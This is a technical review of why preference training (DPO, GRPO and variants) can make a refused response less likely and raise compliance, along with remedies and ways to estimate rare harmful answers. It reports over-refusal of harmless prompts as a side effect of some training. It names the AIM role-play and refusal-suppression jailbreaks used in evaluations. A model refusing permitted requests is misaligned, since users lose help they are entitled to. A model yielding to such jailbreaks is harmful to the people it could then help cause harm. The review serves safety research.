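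On-policy reinforcement learning also lowers the probability of some responses. In GRPO, these are the answers that score below the average for their prompt. *Anchored Policy Optimization* (2026) and Peng and colleagues both derive the pattern seen in the four-output example. When an update penalizes one token, the logits of the alternatives rise in proportion to their current probabilities, so the most probable alternative gains most.

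On-policy methods such as GRPO rarely sample very unlikely outputs, so unlike DPO, they seldom penalize them. The squeezing caused by penalizing such outputs should therefore be much weaker in GRPO.

Preferred responses can still lose probability. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, sampled eight answers to each maths question and kept the questions that had both correct and incorrect answers. For each question, they made a single GRPO update, measured the change in the log-likelihood of the correct answers, and then reset the model. In a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the correct answers to a substantial share of the questions became less likely. In two Qwen models, the correct answers to many questions became only slightly more likely.

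Deng and colleagues use the term "lazy likelihood displacement" for cases where the likelihood of a correct answer falls during training or rises by less than a small threshold. This definition is broader than that of Razin and colleagues, which includes only falls. When Deng and colleagues stopped penalizing incorrect answers, the likelihood of correct answers generally rose much more, so the penalty was the main cause.

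The worst cases involved incorrect answers that were almost right. For example, one answer to "How many odd primes are there below 30?" listed the primes correctly but left out 29 at the end, giving 8 instead of 9. GRPO penalizes every token of such an answer equally, including the correct steps it shares with correct answers.

A score based on hidden embeddings, which extends the multi-token theorem of Razin and colleagues to groups of answers, identified many of these questions. It picked out five of the ten questions with the smallest likelihood change in the DeepSeek model and six in the mathematical Qwen model, while random ranking would have found about two. Reducing the penalty on the tokens most similar to correct answers raised the correct answers' likelihood and improved average benchmark scores by 0.8 to 2.4 percentage points.

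Removing the downward push on bad answers altogether was a worse solution. Without it, some correct answers gained less probability in the Qwen math model, and the average benchmark score was 1.3 points lower than with ordinary GRPO. Pushing bad answers down can raise the probability of good ones, provided the good ones are the most likely alternatives.

### Where the explanations agree and differ

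In all these accounts, displacement results from lowering the probability of the rejected response, and how much probability the chosen response loses depends on the state of the model as well as the text of the pair. The accounts differ in their simplifying assumptions.

| | Squeezing and curvature | Embedding similarity |
|---|---|---|
| What can change in the theory | Output weights only | Hidden embeddings and unembeddings |
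| Time covered | One small step | An instant of training |
| Can the chosen token fall when both tokens follow the same text? | No | Yes |
| Most damaging rejected response | One the model finds unlikely | One the network processes like the chosen response |
| Where the probability goes | The leading output | Outputs that fit the direction from rejected to chosen |

The two mechanisms can operate together in a real network, where all the weights change. Ren and Sutherland consider the results of Razin and colleagues consistent with their own. Their general formula for a training step contains a term for similarity, which only their proof of the squeezing guarantees leaves out.

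The disagreement matters most for on-policy safety data. If squeezing is the cause, on-policy pairs should be relatively safe, since both responses are already fairly likely under the model. If embedding similarity is the cause, displacement is a risk when both responses are refusals. In Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment, displacement occurred on the model's own responses but not on pairs written by other models. The GRPO results fit this pattern, because those answers were on-policy too. Similarity between the two responses therefore looks like the more serious risk for safety training. The evidence isn't conclusive, since the on-policy and off-policy pairs in the refusal experiment differed in more than their similarity, and *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* concludes only that similar pairs "might contribute more than others".

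No theory can yet predict which complete responses will gain probability. Razin and colleagues derive a formula for how the probability of any given response changes, but they found it hard to use it to describe in general which responses gain, or to tell in advance whether displacement will be benign, and they leave the question to future work.

The experiments also cover only models of up to 8 billion parameters, and the GRPO experiments stopped at 3 billion and used only maths. Larger models may represent a refusal and a harmful answer more distinctly, which would weaken the similarity mechanism. They may also make more confident predictions, which would strengthen squeezing. Testing this would require log-likelihoods for the chosen and rejected responses, CHES scores and sampled responses, all from the same safety training run on a much larger model.

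## When does training on refusals make a model comply more often, and what prevents it?

Training on refusals can make a model comply more often when most of the pairs compare one refusal with another. DPO then lowers the probability of the rejected refusal and of similar refusals, and nothing in the loss prevents harmful answers from becoming more likely. Razin and colleagues found this in two small models that already refused most unsafe prompts. Training on pairs that contrasted a refusal with a harmful answer prevented the increase in compliance.

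### The SORRY-Bench experiment

The experiment used 450 unsafe prompts from SORRY-Bench. People had labelled many models' responses to these prompts as refusals or non-refusals. Razin and colleagues dropped 15 prompts that lacked either a refusal or a non-refusal and trained on 85% of the rest, or about 370 prompts.

For each prompt, the model being trained (Gemma-2B-IT or Llama-3-8B-Instruct) wrote two responses at temperature 1. A judge model marked each as a refusal or a non-refusal, and a refusal always beat a non-refusal. When both were the same kind, PairRM, a general reward model, picked the winner. Picking the winner at random gave similar results, so PairRM's preferences didn't cause them.

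DPO then ran for one epoch with β at 0.1 and batches of 32 pairs, which comes to about a dozen updates.

| Model | Refusal rate before | Refusal rate after | Mean change in preferred response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B-IT | 80.5% | 54.8% | −59.2 nats |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 74.4% | 33.4% | −48.1 nats |

These are refusal rates on the training prompts, and the held-out prompts showed similar drops.

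Llama's preferred responses lost 48 nats of log-likelihood on average, but its refusal rate fell by only a factor of 2.2, or 0.8 nats, so other refusals must have made up for most of the loss. The 0.8-nat drop still raised the rate of non-refusals from 25.6% to 66.6%.

One prompt asked for an email to draw retired women into a pyramid scheme. Before training, Llama gave two refusals that differed by a few words and ended with the same offer to help with something else. After training, it wrote the email.

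### Why a pair of refusals can free probability for compliance

Few of the pairs can have contained one refusal and one compliant response. The overall refusal rate equals the share of pairs with two refusals plus half the share of mixed pairs. Over 70% of the pairs contained two refusals, and Llama's overall refusal rate was 74.4%, so at most about 9% of its pairs were mixed. For Gemma the limit is about 21%. These are rough estimates, because the refusal rates come from responses sampled at a temperature of 0.7 and the pairs from responses sampled at 1.

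When both responses in a preference pair are refusals, the loss is the same whether the probability they lose goes to a third refusal or to a harmful answer. Displacement is likely because the two texts are similar, as in the one-token runs where training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" raised the probability of "Yes".

Razin and colleagues also trained the models separately on the pairs with two refusals and the pairs with two non-refusals. Refusal rates dropped in both cases, about as they had on the full data. The drop is less surprising for the non-refusal pairs, because their chosen responses comply with the requests.

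How often this happens outside the experiment depends on the data. In Meta's safety data for Llama 2, both responses were safe in 47% of pairs, though a safe response isn't necessarily a refusal. The risk seems greatest in iterative pipelines, which sample new pairs from the latest model in each round. As the model gets better at refusing, more of its new pairs will contain two refusals.

The drop from 74.4% to 33.4% may not be typical of safety training. The models have 2 and 8 billion parameters, and the prompts come from one benchmark. For each model, Razin and colleagues also chose the largest of five learning rates at which the loss still fell over the epoch. That rate, 5 × 10^−6, is ten times the rate Mouiche and Bahi used, and a lower one might have caused a smaller drop.

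The drop is more striking because refusal was the only goal of the training, so it can't be a tradeoff for greater helpfulness. But developers would normally mix in harmless prompts and other preference data, and the experiment can't show how much of the effect would remain if they did.

### Remedies on the same prompts

Razin and colleagues tried three changes:

- keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalized CHES score, which measures how similarly the model processes the two responses
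- adding an SFT term to the loss, which directly raises the likelihood of the chosen response
- replacing the model's own responses with SORRY-Bench's human-labelled ones, with a random refusal as the chosen response and a random non-refusal as the rejected one.

They ran each with DPO and with IPO, the variant that aims for a fixed margin. The numbers below are mean changes in the log-likelihood of the preferred responses, in nats.

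| Training | Gemma, DPO | Llama, DPO | Gemma, IPO | Llama, IPO | Refusal rate after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 | −73.4 | −65.9 | fell sharply |
| Original pairs and SFT term | +20.2 | +28.6 | +10.1 | +20.3 | did not fall |
| Human-labelled pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 | +27.4 | +26.2 | did not fall |
| 5% of original pairs | −45.7 | −27.7 | −45.9 | −29.2 | rose more than with the SFT term |

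In the last row, filtering raised refusal rates more than the SFT term did, even though the chosen responses became less likely with filtering and more likely with the SFT term. A safety team that selected its method by the log-likelihood of the chosen responses would have picked the method that raised refusal rates less here.

If anything, the comparison gave the SFT term an advantage, because Razin and colleagues tried three weights for it and kept the one that gave the highest refusal rate on the training prompts. But the data still contained the pairs in which both responses were refusals, and raising the likelihood of a refusal doesn't supply the harmful answer those pairs lack.

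Five percent of the training set is about 18 pairs, which is less than one batch. Keeping up to 15% also worked, but beyond that the refusal rate dropped again. This roughly fits the estimate that few pairs were mixed, because the mixed pairs tended to have the lowest scores. The judge had already labelled every response, so a simpler filter could use those labels to keep only the mixed pairs, without embeddings.

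Using only 18 pairs also means less training, which could do less harm whatever the pairs contain. Training on 18 random pairs would test that. But the likelihood of the chosen responses fell by a large amount, which suggests that the model still changed a good deal, and less training alone wouldn't explain why refusals became more common.

The run on human-labelled pairs changes several things. The texts come from other models, every pair contrasts a refusal with a non-refusal, and the learning rate is a fifth as high. Its success is consistent with the similarity explanation, but the run can't separate the effect of similarity from the effects of the other changes.

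### Two weights behind the modified losses

Filtering leaves the loss alone. Most other proposals change it, and a short calculation shows what they can and can't achieve. Mouiche and Bahi work out how one small training step under their own loss changes both responses. The same calculation works for any loss that pushes the chosen response up with some weight a and the rejected one down with some weight b. Write v_w and v_l for the gradients of the two log-likelihoods and η for the learning rate. To a first approximation,

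$$\text{change in chosen} \approx \eta\,\big(a\,\|v_w\|^2 - b\,\langle v_w, v_l\rangle\big),$$

$$\text{change in rejected} \approx \eta\,\big(a\,\langle v_w, v_l\rangle - b\,\|v_l\|^2\big).$$

The inner product ⟨v_w, v_l⟩ measures how much training on one response changes the likelihood of the other. DPO weights the two gradients equally, so the chosen response becomes less likely whenever the inner product exceeds ‖v_w‖². The CHES score has the same form but uses sums of hidden embeddings instead of gradients.

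Suppose ‖v_w‖² is 1, ‖v_l‖² is 4 and the inner product is 1.5. With a fixed at 1, the changes per unit of learning rate are:

| Weight b on the rejected response | Chosen | Rejected | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (DPO) | −0.5 | −2.5 | +2.0 |
| 0.5 | +0.25 | −0.5 | +0.75 |
| 0.3 | +0.55 | +0.3 | +0.25 |

Lowering b keeps the chosen response from becoming less likely, but it also removes most of the drop in the rejected response's likelihood. If b is too low, the rejected response becomes more likely, because training that raises the likelihood of the chosen response raises that of the rejected one too. In this example, both likelihoods move in the desired directions only if b is between 0.375 and 0.67. If the inner product rises to 1.9, the range shrinks to between 0.475 and 0.53. For two nearly identical refusals, almost no value of b works, so dropping the pair makes more sense than reweighting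 it.

### Losses that push the chosen response harder

DPO with an SFT term adds a constant α to the weight on the chosen response. With β at 0.1 and α at 1, which *Rethinking DPO* describes as common settings, the chosen response starts with a weight of 1.05 and the rejected one with 0.05. As the margin grows, the DPO part of both weights shrinks, and training turns into ordinary imitation of the chosen responses.

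*Rethinking DPO* reports training a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters for 100 epochs on 1% of UltraFeedback. With the SFT term, the probability of the chosen responses approached 100% and that of the rejected ones approached zero, while the model moved far from the reference model. In a calculation for a single pair, an α of 0.1 or less left DPO's behaviour about the same, and an α of 10 overwhelmed it.

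DPO-Positive (DPOP) adds a penalty that applies only when the chosen response drops below its reference likelihood. In the form that *Rethinking DPO* gives, with Δ_w and Δ_l as the changes in the two log-likelihoods since the reference model, the loss is

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\Delta_w - \beta\Delta_l - \lambda \max(0, -\beta\Delta_w)\big).$$

DPOP is the same as DPO when the chosen response is more likely than it was under the reference model. When the chosen response is less likely, its weight is 1 + λ times the weight on the rejected one. DPOP can therefore hold the chosen response's likelihood near its starting point, but the loss can still go to zero if only the rejected response's likelihood falls.

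In a toy task with four responses per prompt, two of them outside the training pair, DPOP kept the chosen response from becoming less likely, but in one case barely made it more likely. DPO and DPOP both left some of the outside responses too likely. In safety training, those outside responses would include every harmful answer that isn't in the dataset. DPOP did better on the Qwen model, where it raised the likelihood of the chosen responses, lowered the likelihood of the rejected ones and stayed close to the reference model.

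### Losses that weaken the push on the rejected response

DPO-Shift multiplies the rejected response's log-ratio, Δ_l, by a factor that follows a schedule and is the same for every pair. A factor below one should make the rejected response's likelihood fall less and keep the chosen response's likelihood higher, by an amount that depends on how far below one the factor is.

Lan and colleagues propose a method, MaPPO, in which the weight on the rejected response varies between pairs. The weight is the gap between the two responses' reward-model scores, which range from 0 to 1. In an example with two correct maths answers, the scores are 0.95 and 0.91, so the weight on the rejected answer is 0.04. DPO made both answers far less likely, but MaPPO raised the chosen answer's log-likelihood by 3.9 nats. MaPPO still lowered the rejected answer's log-likelihood by 278 nats, presumably through training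 on other pairs.

MaPPO looks well suited to the SORRY-Bench problem. A reward model that scored safety would give two refusals nearly the same score, so MaPPO would put almost no downward push on the rejected one. When a refusal was paired with a harmful answer, the push would be close to its full strength in DPO. A reward model that scored helpfulness could set the strength of these pushes badly wrong. Lan and colleagues tested MaPPO on general assistant benchmarks.

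Bounded DPO, the proposal in *Rethinking DPO*, replaces the rejected response's probability in the loss with a mixture of its current and reference probabilities:

$$\pi_{\text{mix}}(y_l \mid x) = \lambda\,\pi(y_l \mid x) + (1-\lambda)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x).$$

The mixture can't fall below (1 − λ) times the reference probability, so pushing the rejected response's probability towards zero soon barely reduces the loss. With λ at 0.5, the rejected response starts with half the weight of the chosen one. This drops to 5% of the chosen response's weight after the rejected response's log-probability falls by 3 nats, and to less than 0.01% after it falls by 10.

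The same floor also limits how far the chosen response's probability can fall. If the loss on a pair has not risen since training began, the ratio of the chosen probability to the mixture is at least π_ref(y_w)/π_ref(y_l). Since the mixture is at least (1 − λ)π_ref(y_l), the chosen probability is at least (1 − λ)π_ref(y_w). At λ = 0.5, the chosen response can lose at most half its probability, or about 0.7 nats of log-probability. The average loss over a dataset can fall while the loss on some pairs rises, and the bound does not apply to the chosen responses in those pairs.

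In *Rethinking DPO*'s Qwen run, bounded DPO raised the likelihood of the chosen responses and lowered that of the rejected ones. It also scored higher than DPO on instruction following, 27.15 to 25.25 with the 0.5-billion-parameter model and 74.28 to 72.73 with a 7-billion-parameter one. Each result comes from a single run.

Mouiche and Bahi's Gate-DPO spares rejected responses that are already improbable by multiplying their log-ratio by

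$$g = \sigma\big(50\,(s - \tau)\big).$$

In the sequence-level version, s is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, and in the token-level version it is their 10th percentile. The sequence-level gate, with τ at 0.10, is nearly fully open for fluent text and can close until it is only 0.7% open. The token-level gate, with τ at 0.005, is always at least 43.8% open.

The gate also makes the push on the chosen response shrink more slowly. Suppose the rejected response's log-likelihood has fallen by 50 nats, the chosen response's hasn't changed, and β is 0.1. DPO's updates have shrunk to 0.7% of their maximum. A gate value of 0.1 reduces the margin in the loss to 5 nats, so the push on the chosen response is still 38% of its maximum.

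The gate would hardly limit the fall in likelihood for harmful text that the model is likely to produce. A 200-token answer with a typical token probability of 0.5 starts at a log-probability of −139 nats, and the sequence-level gate is only half closed when that reaches −460. Gating would mainly limit the fall for off-policy texts that the model was never likely to produce.

### Losses with a target

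Like DPO, IPO weights the two responses equally, so it protects the chosen response only by stopping at its target margin. That margin is 5 nats when β is 0.1 and 50 nats when β is 0.01.

The choice may explain why the preferred responses lost much more likelihood in one study than in another. Razin and colleagues used 0.01, and the preferred refusals lost 66 to 73 nats. In Mouiche and Bahi's IPO run on general preferences, training stopped at a margin of 8.48 nats, and the chosen responses lost less than one nat. The data also differed, so a smaller target margin might not have helped the SORRY-Bench models.

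Cal-DPO adds a separate target for each response. As Mouiche and Bahi write the loss, it contains two extra terms,

$$\Big(\Delta_w - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2 + \Big(\Delta_l + \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2.$$

With β at 0.1, Cal-DPO pulls the chosen response's log-likelihood towards a gain of 5 nats and the rejected response's towards a loss of 5 nats. It therefore controls each likelihood as well as the gap between them. Anyone using it for safety training has to decide whether a loss of 5 nats is enough for a harmful response.

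### What Gate-DPO gives up

Mouiche and Bahi compared most of these losses on Pythia-410M and Anthropic-HH. They report the margin and the change in the chosen response's log-likelihood. Subtracting the margin from that change gives the change for the rejected response, which is 1.17 − 8.48 = −7.31 nats for sequence-level gating.

| Method | Margin | Chosen | Rejected | Unrelated texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
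| DPO | 14.45 | −11.90 | −26.35 | −27.55 |
| DPO-Shift | 14.81 | −10.60 | −25.41 | −25.07 |
| IPO | 8.48 | −0.95 | −9.43 | −7.82 |
| Cal-DPO | 7.77 | +1.03 | −6.74 | −3.02 |
| Gate-DPO, sequence level | 8.48 | +1.17 | −7.31 | −1.42 |
| Gate-DPO, token level | 8.90 | +1.30 | −7.60 | −3.86 |

The changes in the log-likelihood of rejected responses that Mouiche and Bahi list separately match those in the table to within 0.01 nats. The table omits DPO after extended SFT, which trains the model to imitate the rejected responses too, because subtraction gives a change of −21.06 nats while the separate list gives −23.26.

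Gating gives up 19 nats of the fall in the rejected response, although the typical rejected response still becomes about 1,500 times less likely.

Whether that lost reduction matters depends on how much of it would have extended to harmful answers in general. Suppose a model answers a prompt harmfully 10% of the time, and training lowers the probability of every harmful answer, relative to refusals, by the amount in the table. With gating, the fall of 7.31 nats would leave one harmful answer in about 13,500 samples, or about 74,000 in a billion. Without gating, the fall of 26.35 nats would leave one in 2.5 trillion, so a billion samples would probably contain none.

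The measurements give little reason to expect such a difference, because plain DPO lowered the likelihood of unrelated texts as much as that of rejected responses. With sequence-level gating, the log-likelihood of rejected responses fell 5.9 nats more than that of unrelated texts. Unless differences in length explain this gap, gating removed the general drop in likelihood and kept the drop specific to rejected responses.

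A comparison at equal margins supports the same interpretation. IPO and sequence-level gating both reached a margin of 8.48 nats, but the log-likelihood of unrelated texts fell by 7.82 nats under IPO and by only 1.42 nats under gating.

Token-level gating made rejected responses more likely on LLaMA-7B. Their log-likelihood changed by +0.08 nats with gating and −0.88 without it, and after extended SFT by +2.17 with gating and +0.15 without it. Mouiche and Bahi attribute the gains to carry-over from the chosen response, as in the last row of the worked example. A gain of 2.17 nats makes a response about nine times as likely, which is harmless if the response is merely less helpful. But if the response gives working instructions for a weapon, training on refusals would have made the model more likely to produce them.

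### Which remedies have evidence from safety data

Razin and colleagues tested CHES filtering, the SFT term, human-labelled pairs and IPO on safety data. SafeDPO also has results on safety data. The results above for DPOP, Cal-DPO, DPO-Shift, bounded DPO, MaPPO and Gate-DPO come from general or mixed preference data, or from maths. Mouiche and Bahi leave the balance between safety and helpfulness to future work.

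SafeDPO has the broadest test, on models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters. Kim and colleagues also used XSTest to check whether the models refuse harmless requests, which the SORRY-Bench experiment can't detect. Their method made harmful responses much rarer, but it doesn't address displacement, because its offset scales the weights on both responses equally and so gives the chosen response no extra protection against losing likelihood.

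SafeDPO also applies the ordinary DPO loss to pairs with two safe responses, so it would keep pairs of two refusals to the same prompt unchanged. That may have done little harm on PKU-SafeRLHF, where the responses come from other models. A developer who applied SafeDPO to a model's own samples would need to remove the two-refusal pairs first.

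## How much does the total probability of a harmful answer fall?

In studies that judged responses before and after preference training and found enough harmful ones to compare, the odds of a harmful answer mostly fell by 1 to 6 nats. In Mouiche and Bahi's Pythia run, the average rejected text's probability fell by much more, 26 nats. In one Portuguese model, DPO separated the chosen responses from the rejected ones in the training pairs without making the model refuse any of the harmful requests in its test.

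The harmful total for a prompt is a sum over too many responses to compute, so researchers sample k responses, have a judge label each one, and take the share labelled harmful:

$$\hat{P}_{\text{harm}}(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} h(y_i; x).$$

For rare answers, the relative error of this estimate is about 1/√(kP), where P is the true total. Measuring a total of 1% to within a tenth of its value takes about 10,000 samples, and the same precision for a total of 0.01% takes about a million.

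Most benchmarks collect only one response to each of several hundred prompts. The harmful-answer rate they report is roughly the total probability of a harmful answer averaged over the prompts, and the riskiest prompts dominate it. If 5 of 100 prompts nearly always produce a harmful answer and the other 95 almost never do, the rate is about 5%. Training that made harmful answers a thousand times rarer on those 95 prompts would hardly change the rate.

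### From rates to log-odds

A ratio of two rates is easy to understand, but its meaning depends heavily on the starting rate. A drop from 90% to 45% and a drop from 2% to 1% both halve the rate, but the first divides the odds of a harmful answer by 11 and the second divides them by 2. The log-odds, log(P/(1 − P)), fall by 2.4 and 0.7 nats respectively.

Log-odds suit preference training because they extend the idea of a margin between two responses to all responses at once. If training lowered the log-probability of every harmful answer by m nats relative to every other response, the log-odds of a harmful answer would fall by exactly m, whatever the starting rate. This happened in the worked example of the RLHF optimum, where a reward gap of 1 and a β of 0.1 lowered the log-odds by 10 nats. When harmful answers are rare, the log-odds change by almost the same amount as the logarithm of their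 total probability.

### DPO on models that already refuse

*When Do Model Internals Help?* (Guan, Chen and Pan, 2026) compares DPO with methods that change a model's internal activations while it writes. The researchers trained three models for two epochs, with β at 0.1, on 5,406 pairs of safe and unsafe responses from PKU-SafeRLHF. The "base" models in their tables are instruction-tuned versions that already refuse most harmful requests, so the comparison measures what another round of training adds.

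The test used the 313 harmful requests in StrongREJECT, a safety benchmark, first as plain requests and then inside two jailbreaks. The AIM jailbreak asks the model to play an amoral character, and the refusal suppression jailbreak discourages the usual wording of a refusal. DeepSeek-V3.2 labelled the answers from both before and after DPO. The last two columns are calculated from the published rates.

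| Model | Request | Before DPO | After DPO | Rate divided by | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | direct | 6.1% | 0% | at least 6 | −1.9 or more |
| Llama-3.1-8B | direct | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.9 | −0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | direct | 0.3% | 0.3% | 1 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | AIM | 83.3% | 1.3% | 64 | −5.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | AIM | 16.6% | 0% | at least 17 | −3.0 or more |
| Qwen2.5-14B | AIM | 23.3% | 6.7% | 3.5 | −1.4 |
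| Qwen2.5-1.5B | refusal suppression | 34.9% | 0.3% | 116 | −5.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | refusal suppression | 29.7% | 0% | at least 31 | −3.8 or more |
| Qwen2.5-14B | refusal suppression | 21.7% | 4.8% | 4.5 | −1.7 |

A rate of zero after training would make the ratio infinite, so those rows show a minimum ratio instead. Zero harmful answers out of 313 is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to 0.95%. The minimum does not account for sampling error in the rate before training.

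The direct requests show little about DPO's effect because the models gave few harmful answers to them even before DPO. The rates correspond to 19, 6 and 1 harmful answers before DPO and 0, 3 and 1 after it. Chance could easily produce a drop from 6 to 3, and for the 14-billion-parameter model the test can't distinguish a large improvement from none. Averaged over the three models, the rate fell from 2.8% to 0.4%, but the smallest model accounted for 19 of the 22 harmful answers eliminated.

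The jailbreaks give a better measurement because they elicit harmful answers more often before DPO. DPO clearly lowered the total probability of a harmful answer in all three models, by 5 to 6 nats in the small Qwen model and by less than 2 in the large one. Each of these figures comes from a single training run.

The judge's errors matter less here than its measured error rate suggests. Guan and colleagues checked it against 624 jailbreak answers that one of them labelled by hand, and it wrongly flagged 6 of the 258 safe ones (2.3%). At that rate, it would have flagged about seven safe answers per model on the direct requests. It flagged at most three answers per model after DPO, so it must make fewer mistakes on plain refusals than on role-play.

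Some of the fall in harmful answers from the small Qwen model came with a general tendency to refuse, and the share of harmless XSTest prompts it refused rose from 47.6% to 69.2%. In Llama-3.1-8B, that share fell slightly, from 10.8% to 8.8%, even though the model gave no harmful answers under either jailbreak. Harmful answers can therefore fall sharply without more refusals of harmless requests.

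### How the fall grows with the data

Guan and colleagues also trained the small Qwen model on different amounts of data and tested it under refusal suppression, where it started at 34.9%.

| Training pairs | Harmful rate after DPO | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 500, one safe and one unsafe response | 28.8% | −0.3 |
| 1,000, one safe and one unsafe response | 24.0% | −0.5 |
| 2,000, one safe and one unsafe response | 12.8% | −1.3 |
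| 5,406, one safe and one unsafe response | 0.3% | −5.2 |
| 63,094, unfiltered | 9.9% | −1.6 |

The unfiltered set is nearly twelve times as large as the filtered one, but training on it reduced the log-odds by less than a third as much. Many of its pairs don't contrast a safe response with an unsafe one, so they give the model little information about which kind to avoid.

Most of the improvement in the rate had happened by 2,000 pairs, but only a quarter of the improvement in log-odds had. The number of epochs stayed the same, so more pairs also meant more updates. With batches of 256 pairs, 2,000 pairs give about 16 updates and 5,406 give about 42, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from extra data and how much from extra updates.

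### SafeDPO and RLHF on the same scale

Kim and colleagues started from an SFT model that gave harmful answers more than half the time, which left much more room for a measurable fall. Their rates convert as follows.

| Training after SFT | Judge | Harmful rate | Rate divided by | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on safety labels | cost model | 54.75% → 27% | 2.0 | −1.2 |
| SafeRLHF | cost model | 54.75% → 8.75% | 6.3 | −2.5 |
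| SafeRLHF | people | 57% → 6.8% | 8.4 | −2.9 |
| SafeDPO | cost model | 54.75% → 4% | 14 | −3.4 |
| SafeDPO | people | 57% → 5.7% | 10 | −3.1 |

In the human ratings, SafeRLHF and SafeDPO differ by 0.2 nats, which is too little to rank them with 200 responses each. GPT-4, as a third judge, flagged none of SafeDPO's responses as harmful.

On XSTest, with GPT-5.1 as the judge, SafeDPO again gave no harmful answers to the 200 unsafe prompts. SafeRLHF gave harmful answers to 15.5% of them, and DPO trained on safety labels did so for 18.5%. SafeDPO also refused 12.4% of the harmless prompts, compared with 3.2% for SafeRLHF and 4% for DPO.

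Ordinary DPO had a much smaller effect here than in the small Qwen model. The two experiments used different starting models, learning rates (10^−6 here and 5 × 10^−5 in the work of Guan and colleagues) and preference pairs. Kim and colleagues treated the safer of two answers as preferred even when both were unsafe.

Preference training can also raise the log-odds of a non-refusal. In the SORRY-Bench experiment, they rose by 1.8 nats in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, although not every non-refusal is harmful.

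### A run that separated the pairs and left behaviour unchanged

*Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (Menezes, Cardoso and Porto, 2026) describes the safety training of a 1.7-billion-parameter model for Brazilian Portuguese. The researchers tried DPO three times over two generations of the model, but it never stopped the model from complying with harmful requests.

In the best-documented attempt, from the first generation, the rejected responses were harmful answers the model had given, and the chosen responses were refusals. After 153 updates with β at 0.1, the training accuracy was close to 100%, meaning that nearly every refusal had become more likely relative to its harmful counterpart. The logged margin was 1.03. The trained model refused none of 16 held-out harmful requests. It also scored 0 out of 4 on its own training prompts, which in context must mean that it refused none of those either.

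Menezes and colleagues explain that the margin compares two fixed texts under teacher forcing, whereas a model's behaviour depends on the first token it picks when generating freely. They argue that if the model is very likely to comply and the dataset is small, DPO can train perfectly without changing that behaviour.

The logged numbers allow a partial test. A margin has no maximum, although Menezes and colleagues call 1.0 perfect. If their software multiplies the margin by β, as Hugging Face's trainer does, 1.03 corresponds to 10.3 nats. The log also gives +0.85 for the chosen responses, so the log-probability of the refusals rose by 8.5 nats and that of the harmful answers fell by only 1.8. The run had sorted the pairs correctly but was far from finished, because at that margin DPO still pushes the responses apart with about half its initial strength.

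The arithmetic supports the point about first tokens. Suppose that a refusal has 40 tokens and that the model starts with the refusing first token 1% of the time. If the 8.5 nats were spread evenly, each token would gain 0.21, and the first token's probability would rise from 1% to about 1.2%. If 4 of the 8.5 nats fell on the first token, its probability would rise to about 55%. We would expect the model to refuse none of 16 requests in the first case, but that result would be practically impossible in the second. A first token that started out much rarer than 1% could also explain the result, and log-likelihoods for each token would show which explanation is right.

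The small dataset is a less convincing cause, because the third attempt used about 28,400 pairs of harmless and harmful responses from other sources and still didn't make the model safe. A strong tendency to comply can be overcome, since DPO took the small Qwen model from 83.3% to 1.3% under AIM.

I would look at the learning rate first, since Menezes and colleagues used 10^−6 and Guan and colleagues used one 50 times higher.

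Both groups trained adapters, small sets of added weights, and left the original weights fixed. An earlier Manacá round used half the learning rate and 24 updates, and its logged margin reached only 0.006, so the margin was still growing quickly as training increased. A higher learning rate or more updates might have changed the model's behaviour.

Menezes and colleagues used SFT to train the second-generation model on 1,539 refusals mixed with harmless examples, and its refusal rate on 218 held-out harmful requests rose from between 1% and 3% to 97.2%. The log-odds of a non-refusal fell by 7 to 8 nats, more than in any DPO run above. This fits the first-token explanation, because SFT directly raises the probability of the refusal's first token in every refusal example.

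### What 10,000 samples per request reveal

Testing one answer per request misses most of the remaining harm. Angell and colleagues tested five safety-trained models on the same 313 StrongREJECT requests, without jailbreaks. They compared each model's greedy answer with 10,000 answers sampled at temperature 1, and counted the requests that produced at least one harmful answer.

| Model | Greedy answer | 10,000 samples |
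|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B is also one of the models that Guan and colleagues trained further. They counted six harmful answers before DPO and three after it, but the model can answer nearly three quarters of these requests harmfully, so those counts cover only a small part of the risk.

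The 74.0% is the share of requests that drew at least one harmful answer in 10,000 samples, and the probability that any one answer is harmful is much lower. A request with a 0.01% total probability of a harmful answer has a 63% chance of drawing at least one in 10,000 samples. If every request had the same total, 74.0% would correspond to a total of about 0.013%. Totals vary widely between requests, so their average must be higher. Even at 0.013%, a million requests a day would draw about 130 harmful answers.

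With so many samples, a judge that wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000 could produce similar figures for a perfectly safe model. But the judge flagged 17.9% of Olmo's requests, so if false alarms were equally likely on every request, their rate could be at most about 2 in 100,000. That rate is too low to explain the 74.0% for Llama, unless Llama's safe answers are much easier to mistake for harmful ones.

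### Estimating rare harm with fewer samples

Drawing 10,000 answers to each of 313 requests takes more than 3 million answers per model. Angell and colleagues reduce the cost with importance sampling, a standard method for estimating rare events. They sample from a less safe version of the model, q, which gives harmful answers more often, and then correct for the difference:

$$P_{\text{harm}}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\left[\frac{p(y \mid x)}{q(y \mid x)}\, h(y; x)\right].$$

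Here p is the model under test. Each harmful sample is weighted by the ratio of its likelihood under p to its likelihood under q, and harmless samples count as zero. Teacher forcing gives both likelihoods.

Suppose p answers harmfully once in 10,000 times and q does so half the time, with every harmful answer 5,000 times as likely under q. Among 500 samples from q, about 250 are harmful, and each of those gets a weight of 1/5,000. The weights add up to 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives 0.0001, the correct total probability of a harmful answer under p. If the 500 samples were drawn directly from p, there would be a 95% chance that none were harmful.

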